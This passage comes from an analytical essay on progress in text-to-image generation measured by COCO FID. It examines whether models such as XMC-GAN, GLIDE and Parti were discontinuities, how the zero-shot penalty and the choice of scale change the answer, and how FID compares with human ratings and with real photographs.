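| No correction | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Re-Imagen's, 1.3 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
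| Make-A-Scene's, 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Parti's, 2.2 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| LAFITE's, 3.3 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 13.6 |

The published scores give a corrected lead of about 2 to 11 years. The upper end depends on LAFITE's ratio, which is probably too high for Imagen. Without that ratio, the upper end is about 8.5 years.

Starting the trend at AttnGAN instead of StackGAN more than doubles Imagen's lead in every row, so the range would stay wide even if the penalty were measured perfectly. The row that uses Parti's ratio is not independent evidence. Parti and Imagen have nearly the same zero-shot score, so dividing Imagen's score by Parti's ratio roughly reproduces the score of the fine-tuned Parti.

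### Why GLIDE appears decades ahead

Among zero-shot models, GLIDE's drop in FID from 26.94 to 12.24 is about 30 years ahead of trend if DALL-E scored 27.5, and about 16 years ahead if it scored 28. Moving DALL-E's posting date within February 2021 changes the 30-year estimate by a year or more. Both estimates are well over ten years, a mark that no single step in the COCO-trained table passes.

However, GLIDE cut the record FID by a factor of 2.2, slightly less than XMC-GAN's factor of 2.3. At the GANs' rates of 29% and 17% a year, GLIDE would be 2.3 or 4.2 years ahead, almost the same as XMC-GAN.

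The difference comes from the prior trend. DALL-E, CogView and LAFITE are within about 2% of one another over nine months, an improvement of 2.6% a year if DALL-E scored 27.5. The method divides by this rate, so a rate close to zero gives a huge result. If LAFITE had scored 10% better, at about 24.2, the trend would have been 15% a year and GLIDE only 4.2 years ahead. If LAFITE had scored 27.6 instead of 26.94, a difference well within measurement error, the trend from DALL-E to LAFITE would have shown scores getting worse, and the calculation would have had no meaningful answer.

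A second problem is that DALL-E, CogView and LAFITE came from three teams, used different amounts of data and had little in common besides the test. Nothing suggests that they belong to a steady trend that would have continued at 2.6% a year. DALL-E was the first model of its kind, and others had only nine months to build something comparable and improve on it.

GLIDE's discontinuity therefore isn't robust in AI Impacts' sense. The 16 to 30 years measure how flat three early scores happened to be, and are of very little help in judging how surprising a score of 12.24 should have been.

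The XMC-GAN paper contains an even more extreme case, a test on COCO photographs with the much longer descriptions from Localized Narratives. AttnGAN had an FID of 51.80 on these, TReCS had 48.70 about three years later, and XMC-GAN had 14.12. By the same arithmetic, XMC-GAN would be about sixty years ahead of the trend. The fall was even steeper than on the ordinary captions, which supports the view that XMC-GAN was a real improvement, but two earlier scores that differ by 6% are not enough to establish a trend.

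After GLIDE, the zero-shot trend is so steep that no later model stands out from it. Imagen is 0.3 years ahead of the trend, DALL-E 2 is 0.1 years ahead, and Make-A-Scene and Parti are slightly behind. FID fell by an average of 65% a year from DALL-E to Imagen, far faster than any rate the GANs sustained. The zero-shot chart is better evidence for a faster pace in 2022 than for a jump in any one month, though part of that pace comes from starting with DALL-E, which was not trained for the test.

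### Linear, logarithmic and inverse scales

All of these results assume that FID normally falls by a fixed percentage a year. The alternatives are a fixed number of points a year, or a fixed yearly rise in 1 ÷ FID. The choice has a large effect:

| Step | Linear (years) | Logarithmic (years) | Inverse (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMC-GAN, trend from StackGAN | 0.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| XMC-GAN, trend from AttnGAN | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
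| XMC-GAN, re-measured scores | 2.4 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| Parti over the previous record, trend from StackGAN | 0.1 | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| GLIDE, with DALL-E at 28 | 10.8 | 15.9 | 24.7 |
| GLIDE, with DALL-E at 27.5 | 20.4 | 29.9 | 46.0 |

A linear trend is the easiest to reject, because the line from StackGAN to DF-GAN reaches an FID of zero in February 2022 and then becomes negative, which is impossible. AI Impacts gave a similar reason for doubting the linear scale in the AlexNet case: reducing an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. Likewise, reducing FID from 74 to 73 is a much smaller achievement than reducing it from 7 to 6.

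Choosing between the logarithmic and inverse scales is harder, and the GAN scores aren't enough to do it. Predicting OP-GAN's FID from those of AttnGAN and DF-GAN gives 24.2 on the inverse scale, 24.8 on the logarithmic scale and 25.5 on the linear scale. The actual score was 24.70, within about 3% of all three.

An advantage of the logarithmic scale is that it gives the same number of years ahead of the trend for FID, which is a squared distance, as for its square root. Taking the square root halves every difference in logarithms, both in the trend and in the new step, so their ratio doesn't change. On the inverse scale the result does change, and XMC-GAN is 8.6 years ahead of the trend from AttnGAN using the inverse of FID but 5.9 years ahead using the inverse of its square root. Nothing about image generation makes the squared distance the more natural choice.

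The inverse scale also greatly magnifies small differences at low scores. Going from 3.22 to 3.00 would count for more than the improvement from AttnGAN to DF-GAN. The scale puts the fine-tuned Parti 27 to 49 years ahead of the extended GAN trends. A change in resizing or in the reference photographs could shift FID by a few tenths, which would then count as years of progress.

The logarithmic scale still seems the best of the three, though it is not quite right either, because it treats zero as the limit when even real photographs score above zero. On the inverse scale, XMC-GAN's departure from the trend exceeds ten years, but only with the re-measured scores.

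This sensitivity also appears outside FID. In AI Impacts' investigation, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fit the earlier warships better.

### Whether a ten-year threshold suits a six-year record

AI Impacts designed its thresholds for trends that mostly run for decades or centuries. The COCO record covers less than six years. Before XMC-GAN, the FID was halving every two to four years, so ten years of progress at that rate would reduce it by a factor of roughly 6 to 32.

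XMC-GAN would have needed an FID of 0.6 to be ten years ahead of the trend from StackGAN. Even COCO's own training photographs score worse than that, so no model could realistically have passed. To be ten years ahead of the trend from AttnGAN, it would have needed 3.2, about what Parti achieved after fine-tuning a year and a half later. Because the test was almost impossible to pass, XMC-GAN's failure is weak evidence that progress was smooth.

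Smaller departures still matter for forecasting. Someone who extended the GAN trends in August 2020 would have expected a score of 9.33 in January 2023 or February 2025, depending on where the trend started, but it came in January 2021. That error of two to four years would have been serious for anyone planning around the capabilities of image generators, even though AI Impacts would not report it as a discontinuity.

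With a short record, a step can be compared with all the progress before it. Measured by the logarithm of FID, XMC-GAN's step was two-thirds as large as all the progress from StackGAN to DF-GAN. It was 1.6 times as large as the progress from AttnGAN to DF-GAN, or 3.3 times on the re-measured scores. AlexNet's step was about five times as large as the improvement between the two earlier competitions, judging by AI Impacts' result of four years. By this measure XMC-GAN was a smaller departure than AlexNet, although the two are similar when measured in years.

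This comparison has the same weakness as the original when little progress came before. GLIDE's step was about 38 times as large as the improvement from DALL-E to LAFITE, again because that improvement was almost zero. Shortening the threshold to, say, three years would not help either. XMC-GAN would then be a discontinuity if the trend starts at AttnGAN but not if it starts at StackGAN, so the result would still depend on the choice of starting point.

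### Published treatments of the COCO scores

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on the COCO scores. The closest is a chart in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, an annual survey of the field. The chart shows eleven models, from AttnGAN to Imagen, and marks which ones were trained on COCO. The accompanying text says that Imagen has the best score of the recent systems but doesn't estimate a rate of progress.

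The chart would mislead anyone who tried to read a trend from it. Its scores come from the Imagen paper, including the doubtful 17.89 for DALL-E. With that figure, neither CogView nor LAFITE improved on DALL-E, so GLIDE would have only one record before it, and AI Impacts' method would give no result.

The order of the bars is a bigger problem. Within each year, the AI Index sorts the models from worst score to best rather than by date. XMC-GAN, from January 2021, appears after GLIDE, from December, and the 2021 scores seem to fall steadily, from 20.79 to 17.89, 12.24, 9.33 and 8.12. In order of release, the best score drops from 21.42 to 9.33 at the start of the year, then falls only to 8.12 by the end of it.

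The LessWrong discussion *researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* suggests that the rewards for setting a new record lead researchers to publish more intermediate results, so records improve in smaller steps. One contributor adds that progress can still be discontinuous. If several teams had published GANs with scores of 18, 15 and 12 in late 2020, XMC-GAN's improvement would have looked ordinary.

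Intermediate records can also make a departure from the trend look larger. LAFITE and Make-A-Scene improved on XMC-GAN only slightly, which established a slow pace before the fine-tuned Parti. Parti is 1.7 years ahead of the trend from StackGAN, but it would be only 0.7 years ahead without those two records, because its improvement would then be spread over the seventeen months since XMC-GAN.

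## Checking the scores against human judgement and real photographs

The trend calculations assume that a lower FID means better pictures. Several teams in the record also paid people to compare pictures, so this assumption can be checked at some of the largest steps. For the GANs, the raters' preferences mostly match the FID scores. But when raters compared web-trained models with GANs trained on COCO, they favoured the web-trained models much more strongly than the difference in FID would suggest.

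### Raters and FID on the GANs

Hinz and colleagues took 5,000 COCO captions and generated a picture for each caption with each of five GANs. Two hundred raters saw the five pictures together and picked the one that best showed the caption, giving 10,000 answers in total. If the models had been equally good, each would have won about 20% of the time.

| Model | FID, measured by Hinz and colleagues | Share of raters' choices |
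|---|---|---|
| OP-GAN | 24.70 | 25.2% |
| DM-GAN | 27.34 | 22.4% |
| AttnGAN | 33.10 | 16.8% |
| AttnGAN with an object pathway | 33.35 | 14.7% |
| Obj-GAN | 36.52 | 21.0% |

The two columns give the same order except for Obj-GAN, which has the worst FID but came third with the raters. The Inception Score did not predict the raters' choices.

To evaluate XMC-GAN, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 captions and asked five people per caption to rank pictures from four models, once for realism and once for how well they matched the text. XMC-GAN came first in 77.3% of the realism rankings and 74.1% of the text rankings. OP-GAN was second, with 9.9% and 9.7%. With four models, chance would give 25%, so the result is stronger than it sounds in the paper's abstract, which says that people "prefer" XMC-GAN 77.3% of the time, as if only two models were compared.

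FID also ranked XMC-GAN first and OP-GAN second. The Inception Score ranked them third and fourth, behind CP-GAN and SD-GAN. An object detector found the right objects slightly more often in CP-GAN's pictures (77.0% of the time) than in real photographs (75.0%), but raters still preferred XMC-GAN. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can do well on both the Inception Score and the detector test by repeatedly drawing one convincing example of each kind of object.

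OP-GAN appears in both studies, so the advance from AttnGAN to OP-GAN can be roughly compared with the advance from OP-GAN to XMC-GAN. Raters in the first study chose OP-GAN 1.5 times as often as AttnGAN. In the second study, raters ranked XMC-GAN best for matching the text 7.6 times as often as OP-GAN. The second advance was about five times as large as the first when measured by the logarithms of these ratios, and 3.3 times as large when measured by the logarithm of FID.

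Judged by humans, XMC-GAN therefore looks like an even bigger departure from the earlier pace. The calculation is crude. It relies on studies with different raters and assumes the odds of raters preferring one model to another don't depend on which other models they are shown. Neither study included DF-GAN, which may already have achieved part of the improvement.

### DALL-E and the blur test

DALL-E is the first model in the record for which raters and FID clearly disagree. Ramesh and colleagues compared it with DF-GAN, which had the best published FID of the three GANs they tested. Five people judged each pair of pictures, and the majority found DALL-E's more realistic for 90.0% of the captions and a better match to the caption for 93.3%. But DALL-E's FID was up to 2 points worse than the best GAN's in the same paper.

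A majority vote makes a preference look stronger than it is. If each rater had a 75% chance of preferring DALL-E's picture, at least three out of five would prefer it about 90% of the time. The result is still lopsided, but it isn't directly comparable with percentages that count single votes.

DALL-E's tokenizer loses fine detail, which explains some of the disagreement. To see how much this loss affected the score, Ramesh and colleagues blurred the real photographs and the pictures from DALL-E and the GANs, then recalculated FID. Blurring removes fine texture but leaves the shapes, colours and layout.

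With a slight blur of radius 1, DALL-E had the best FID by about 6 points, and its lead tended to grow as the blur increased. Its lack of fine detail had therefore hidden an advantage in larger features when the pictures were sharp. The raters preferred DALL-E even though they saw sharp pictures, so the missing detail evidently affected their judgement less than it affected FID.

The DALL-E team had a good reason to blur the images, though a sceptic could object that it chose a test that favoured its own model. The tokenizer was known to lose detail, and DALL-E's lead did not depend on one carefully chosen blur radius. LAFITE gives some independent support, because its disadvantage from not training on COCO's photographs also disappeared once the images were blurred enough.

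The blur test also suggests that some of the sudden drop in FID from DALL-E's 27.5 to GLIDE's 12.24 came from recovering fine detail, since GLIDE doesn't use an image tokenizer like DALL-E's.

### Parti against XMC-GAN

DF-GAN was a weak baseline by the time DALL-E appeared, since XMC-GAN had reached less than half of DF-GAN's FID a month earlier. Yu and colleagues provide a better test of the change from COCO-trained to zero-shot models by comparing zero-shot Parti with XMC-GAN on 1,000 COCO captions, again with five raters per caption. A majority of raters preferred Parti for realism on 91.7% of the captions and for matching the text on 90.5%.

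Nobody would expect this from the published FIDs. Parti's 7.23 is better than XMC-GAN's 9.33 by a factor of only 1.3, which could be a difference in measurement. Raters preferred Make-A-Scene for realism over its developers' own version of DALL-E by a smaller majority, 81.0%, even though Make-A-Scene's FID was better by a factor of at least 2.9.

Correcting for COCO training explains most of the mismatch between the FID scores and the human vote. The fine-tuned Parti scores 3.22, and XMC-GAN's FID is 2.9 times as high. That gap is more consistent with such a one-sided vote, although the raters saw only images from the zero-shot version. The vote is also the most direct human evidence that comparing zero-shot and COCO-trained scores without a correction understates progress.

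On the longer descriptions in Localized Narratives, the older XMC-GAN even has a better FID than Parti, 14.12 against 15.97, though XMC-GAN was trained on that dataset and Parti was not. Yu and colleagues compared the two models' pictures side by side and found Parti's much better in both realism and fit to the text. They call this a "cautionary tale" about relying on FID alone. They judged the pictures themselves rather than using raters, and they had a model to promote, but raters also preferred Parti's pictures in the study on ordinary COCO captions.

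When raters judged XMC-GAN's image more realistic than Parti's, it was mostly because Parti had produced a cartoon or an illustration. Many of these pictures matched the caption well, but raters were unlikely to choose them as the more realistic image. COCO's bias towards photographs can therefore hurt a web-trained model in human ratings as well as in FID, though evidently much less.

### Imagen beside real photographs

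Comparing models with each other doesn't show how far the better one is from a real photograph. Saharia and colleagues picked 200 COCO photographs, had Imagen generate a picture from a caption of each, and asked people which of the two looked more real. A perfect generator's pictures would be chosen 50% of the time. Imagen's were chosen 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when the captions and photographs did not involve people.

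Another group of raters saw one picture at a time and said whether the caption described it accurately. A "yes" counted as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4 and the real photographs 91.9, a difference within the margin of error. The team used only answers from people who got at least 80% of the control questions right, which left 73 ratings per picture for realism and 51 for caption accuracy.

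The caption result shows that COCO had become too easy a test of whether images match their captions. A better model could hardly score higher, because even real photographs with their own captions got only 91.9. Imagen might still fail at counting, unusual combinations or writing words in a picture, but COCO's everyday captions would seldom reveal these failures.

Saharia and colleagues built DrawBench for this reason. It has 200 prompts in 11 categories, including colours, numbers of objects, spatial relations, rare words and unlikely scenes. Raters see eight pictures from each of two models and say which set they prefer, if either.

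On DrawBench, raters preferred Imagen with T5-XXL to the version with CLIP's text encoder in all 11 categories, although the two had tied on COCO. They also preferred Imagen to the public version of DALL-E 2, to GLIDE and to Latent Diffusion.

Parti's developers likewise wrote PartiPrompts, a set of 1,600 prompts. Raters preferred the 20-billion-parameter Parti to the 3-billion version on 62.7% of these prompts for text match and 56.8% for realism. The larger model's advantage was greatest on prompts for images with written words, unusual viewpoints or imaginary scenes. Its COCO FID was 7.23, against 8.10 for the smaller model, but these scores don't show which kinds of prompts it handled better.

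COCO therefore probably understates some of the progress made in 2022, because its captions never tested some of the abilities that improved. This problem is separate from the zero-shot penalty, so correcting for training data would not fix it.

### Changes that lowered FID without pleasing raters

Some changes within a single system also worsened its FID but improved its ratings. Adding the scene layout to Make-A-Scene slightly worsened its FID, but raters found the version with the layout more realistic in 65.3% of comparisons. A later version, with pictures of 512 × 512 pixels and more emphasis on objects, had a worse FID than the published one (8.70 instead of 7.55), but raters preferred its image quality in 62.0% of comparisons. Guidance improved both the FID and the ratings.

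Otani, Togashi and colleagues ran the broadest test in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). They gave 1,000 COCO captions to four zero-shot models, including Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model based on Latent Diffusion. Three people rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how real it looked and how well it matched the caption.

| Source of the pictures | FID | Realism, out of 5 | Match with caption, out of 5 |
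|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 29.57 | 2.19 | 3.55 |
| Stable Diffusion | 32.19 | 3.09 | 4.35 |
| LAFITE | 34.46 | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| GLIDE, small public version | 39.80 | 2.56 | 2.96 |
| Real photographs | – | 4.49 | 4.78 |

The rank correlation between FID and realism is zero for these four models, so their FID scores do not help predict which looked more real. Otani and colleagues point out that CogView2's pictures have more irregular textures and other artefacts than Stable Diffusion's, yet CogView2 has the better FID.

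Four models are a small sample, and the FIDs of CogView2 and Stable Diffusion are within 10% of each other, which is too close for their order to mean much. The comparison between GLIDE and LAFITE is clearer, because GLIDE's FID is 16% worse but raters found its pictures considerably more realistic. The FID of 39.80 is for the small public GLIDE, so it can't be used to judge the full model's 12.24.

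The study also included CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its caption. LAFITE scored 0.82 and Stable Diffusion 0.78, both higher than the 0.76 for real photographs, though people rated the real photographs best. LAFITE was trained partly to score well with CLIP, so its high score is not surprising. But the researchers say Stable Diffusion was not optimised for CLIPScore, so its result suggests that the measure was no longer useful for the best models.

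FID seems to work best when the models are similar in kind but differ widely in quality. It ranked most of the GANs correctly, and those had all trained on the same photographs. The four models in the newer study differ in training data, design and the kinds of mistakes they make, as do the early and late entries in the COCO record.

### How reliable are the raters?

Human evaluations are often missing or poorly documented. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers, including those on XMC-GAN, Imagen and Parti, and found that 17 had no human evaluation. Only four reported how many ratings each picture received, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

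The choice of raters can greatly change the result. In a trial with 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion, experienced crowdworkers from any country rated realism at 3.81 out of 5 on average. When the researchers accepted only workers in English-speaking countries, the average fell to 2.83. The first group worked faster and agreed less with one another, which suggests that many of them were not paying attention.

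A stable ranking also requires enough captions. For their four models, Otani and colleagues put the number at more than 100 in one place and more than 500 in another. Imagen's study used 200, though it collected many more ratings per picture than most studies.

However, careless raters are unlikely to have produced the biggest results. Someone who clicks at random chooses each of two models half the time, which pulls the vote towards 50%. Random clicking could therefore hide part of DALL-E's advantage over DF-GAN, or Parti's over XMC-GAN, but could not create a 90% majority. It is more of a concern for Imagen's 39.5%, because it would make Imagen's pictures seem closer to real photographs than they are, though the control questions should have limited this.

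A more serious weakness is that the developers of the winning model ran nearly all of these studies. They chose the models to compare against, the questions and the sampling settings. Otani and colleagues are an exception, but they did not test XMC-GAN or, apart from the reduced GLIDE, any model that set a zero-shot record after LAFITE.

### What real photographs score

If an FID near zero meant that pictures looked real, real photographs should always score well. Four measurements of real or retrieved images against COCO's validation photographs show that they don't:

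| Images compared with the validation photographs | FID |
|---|---|
| Random COCO training photographs, second protocol | 2.47 |
| Random COCO training photographs, measured by Hinz and colleagues | 6.09 |
| COCO training photographs chosen to match the captions | 6.82 |
| Images from Parti's training data chosen to match the captions | 17.97 |

The fine-tuned Parti's 3.22 and the real photographs' 6.09 come from different protocols, so the lower score does not show that Parti's pictures are more like COCO than COCO's own photographs are. Hinz and colleagues drew 30,000 photographs from the training set three times and compared them with the whole validation set. Yu and colleagues compared 30,000 generated pictures with 30,000 validation photographs, prepared the images as the DALL-E team had done, and calculated FID with a PyTorch program.

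Parti's 3.22 is therefore best compared with the 2.47 for real photographs, which Yu and colleagues list in the same table. Parti still scored slightly worse, as one would expect.

The gap between 2.47 and 6.09 is more worrying for the record. Both scores compare random COCO training photographs with COCO validation photographs, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain it. Hinz and colleagues, who reported the higher score, used the full reference set, which should have lowered their score slightly. That leaves the code and the preparation of the images, which together seem to have changed the score by a factor of 2.5, compared with at most 1.55 among the re-measured GANs.

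A difference of 3.6 points hardly matters for StackGAN's 74.05, but it could matter a lot for XMC-GAN's 9.33. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 6.09 for real images, but they seem to have copied it from Hinz and colleagues, so it is not clear which protocol their own resembles. If XMC-GAN's score includes the extra 3.6 points, it would be about 5.7 on Parti's protocol. XMC-GAN's improvement on the earlier GANs would then be larger than the published scores suggest, and the fine-tuned Parti's improvement on XMC-GAN would shrink from a factor of 2.9 to 1.8.

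This adjustment is only a rough guide, because a change in image processing may not add the same number of points to every model's score. Still, it is another reason to trust the large drops in FID more than the exact values of the lowest scores.

The last two rows of the table come from a simple search system that Yu and colleagues built to test whether Parti was better than finding an existing picture. A separate network converted every training image and each caption into lists of numbers, and the system returned the image whose numbers were closest to the caption's.

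The retrieval system scored 6.82 when it searched COCO's training photographs. The published scores for XMC-GAN, LAFITE and Make-A-Scene were all worse, even though those models were trained on COCO. The fine-tuned Parti was the first model in the COCO-trained record to score better than the retrieval system.

The system chose photographs to suit the captions, but they scored worse than random ones because it often returned the same photograph for similar captions. The 30,000 captions produced only 17,782 different photographs. Repetition worsens FID, which does not measure whether an image matches its caption.

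Another test in the same paper does measure how well pictures match their captions. A program writes a new caption for each picture, and a score called CIDEr measures how closely it agrees with the original. Random photographs scored 4.8, retrieved ones 84.1, Parti's pictures 83.9 and the correct photographs 108.3. The random photographs had the best FID in the table above, even though they had almost nothing to do with the captions.

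Images retrieved from Parti's training data had an FID of 17.97, compared with 7.23 for the pictures Parti generated. Yet raters found the retrieved images, which came mostly from the web, slightly more realistic, preferring them for 54.8% of captions. A lower FID therefore does not mean that a model's pictures look more real. They may only be more varied and more like COCO's snapshots.

The search system also gives an independent estimate of the advantage of using COCO. Its zero-shot score is 2.6 times its score with COCO's photographs, between Parti's ratio of 2.2 and LAFITE's 3.3. Its ratio on Localized Narratives is 2.0. No network had to learn to draw, so the difference comes from the choice of images, including their style and how often the system repeats them. The comparison supports a sizeable zero-shot penalty, although the amount of repetition may differ between the two collections.

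On the harder prompts of PartiPrompts, raters preferred Parti's pictures to the search system's for 63.2% of prompts on realism and 75.9% on matching the text. COCO's captions mostly describe ordinary scenes, such as dogs on couches, that are easy to find in photographs. They leave out many of the strange scenes that people ask image generators for, where generating a picture is more useful than searching because few photographs exist.

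### COCO FID after 2022

Zero-shot scores improved little after Imagen and Parti. Re-Imagen reached 6.88 by late 2022 with the help of retrieved images. In 2023, GigaGAN, a large GAN trained on web images, scored 9.09, which was not a record but was much better than LAFITE's zero-shot 26.94 and slightly better than DALL-E 2's score. Diffusion alone therefore doesn't explain the fall in zero-shot scores, since a GAN could make most of the same progress with enough data and a larger network.

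SDXL, a 2023 successor to the first Stable Diffusion models, had a worse COCO FID than they did, even though people preferred its pictures. By then, choosing between general-purpose models by their COCO FID could mean choosing the worse one.

CMMD, a metric proposed in 2024, is designed to fix some of FID's technical faults. It replaces the Inception network with CLIP and uses a distance that does not assume the features are Gaussian and can be estimated without bias. This should help with small samples and with mixed collections such as COCO. But it might favour models trained using CLIP, as CLIPScore appears to favour LAFITE.

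Researchers still use COCO FID to compare versions of the same model. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) tests whether better training captions improve an image generator. Training on rewritten captions improved the generator's COCO FID significantly, while the same amount of training on the same images with their original web captions improved it only a little. The paper also calculates FID on objects cut out of the pictures, which is a more detailed check than FID on whole scenes.

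Comparing two versions of one model is a much safer use of the score than comparing Imagen with XMC-GAN. Both versions were trained on the same images, and the same team measures them in the same way, so most of the problems with the historical record don't arise. Papers from 2026 still report COCO FID, including *Ambient Dataloops*, whose scores are worse than Imagen's from four years earlier, so a new paper evidently doesn't need to beat the old record to be worth publishing. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* found that the score can get worse on COCO while the pictures improve, so it needs caution even within one model.

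Leading models are now compared mostly by asking people to choose between images made from varied prompts. DrawBench and PartiPrompts were early sets of such prompts, and public leaderboards now rank commercial image generators by votes between pairs of anonymous pictures. These votes can't show the trend from 2016 to 2022, because nobody collected them in the same way for the models of those years.
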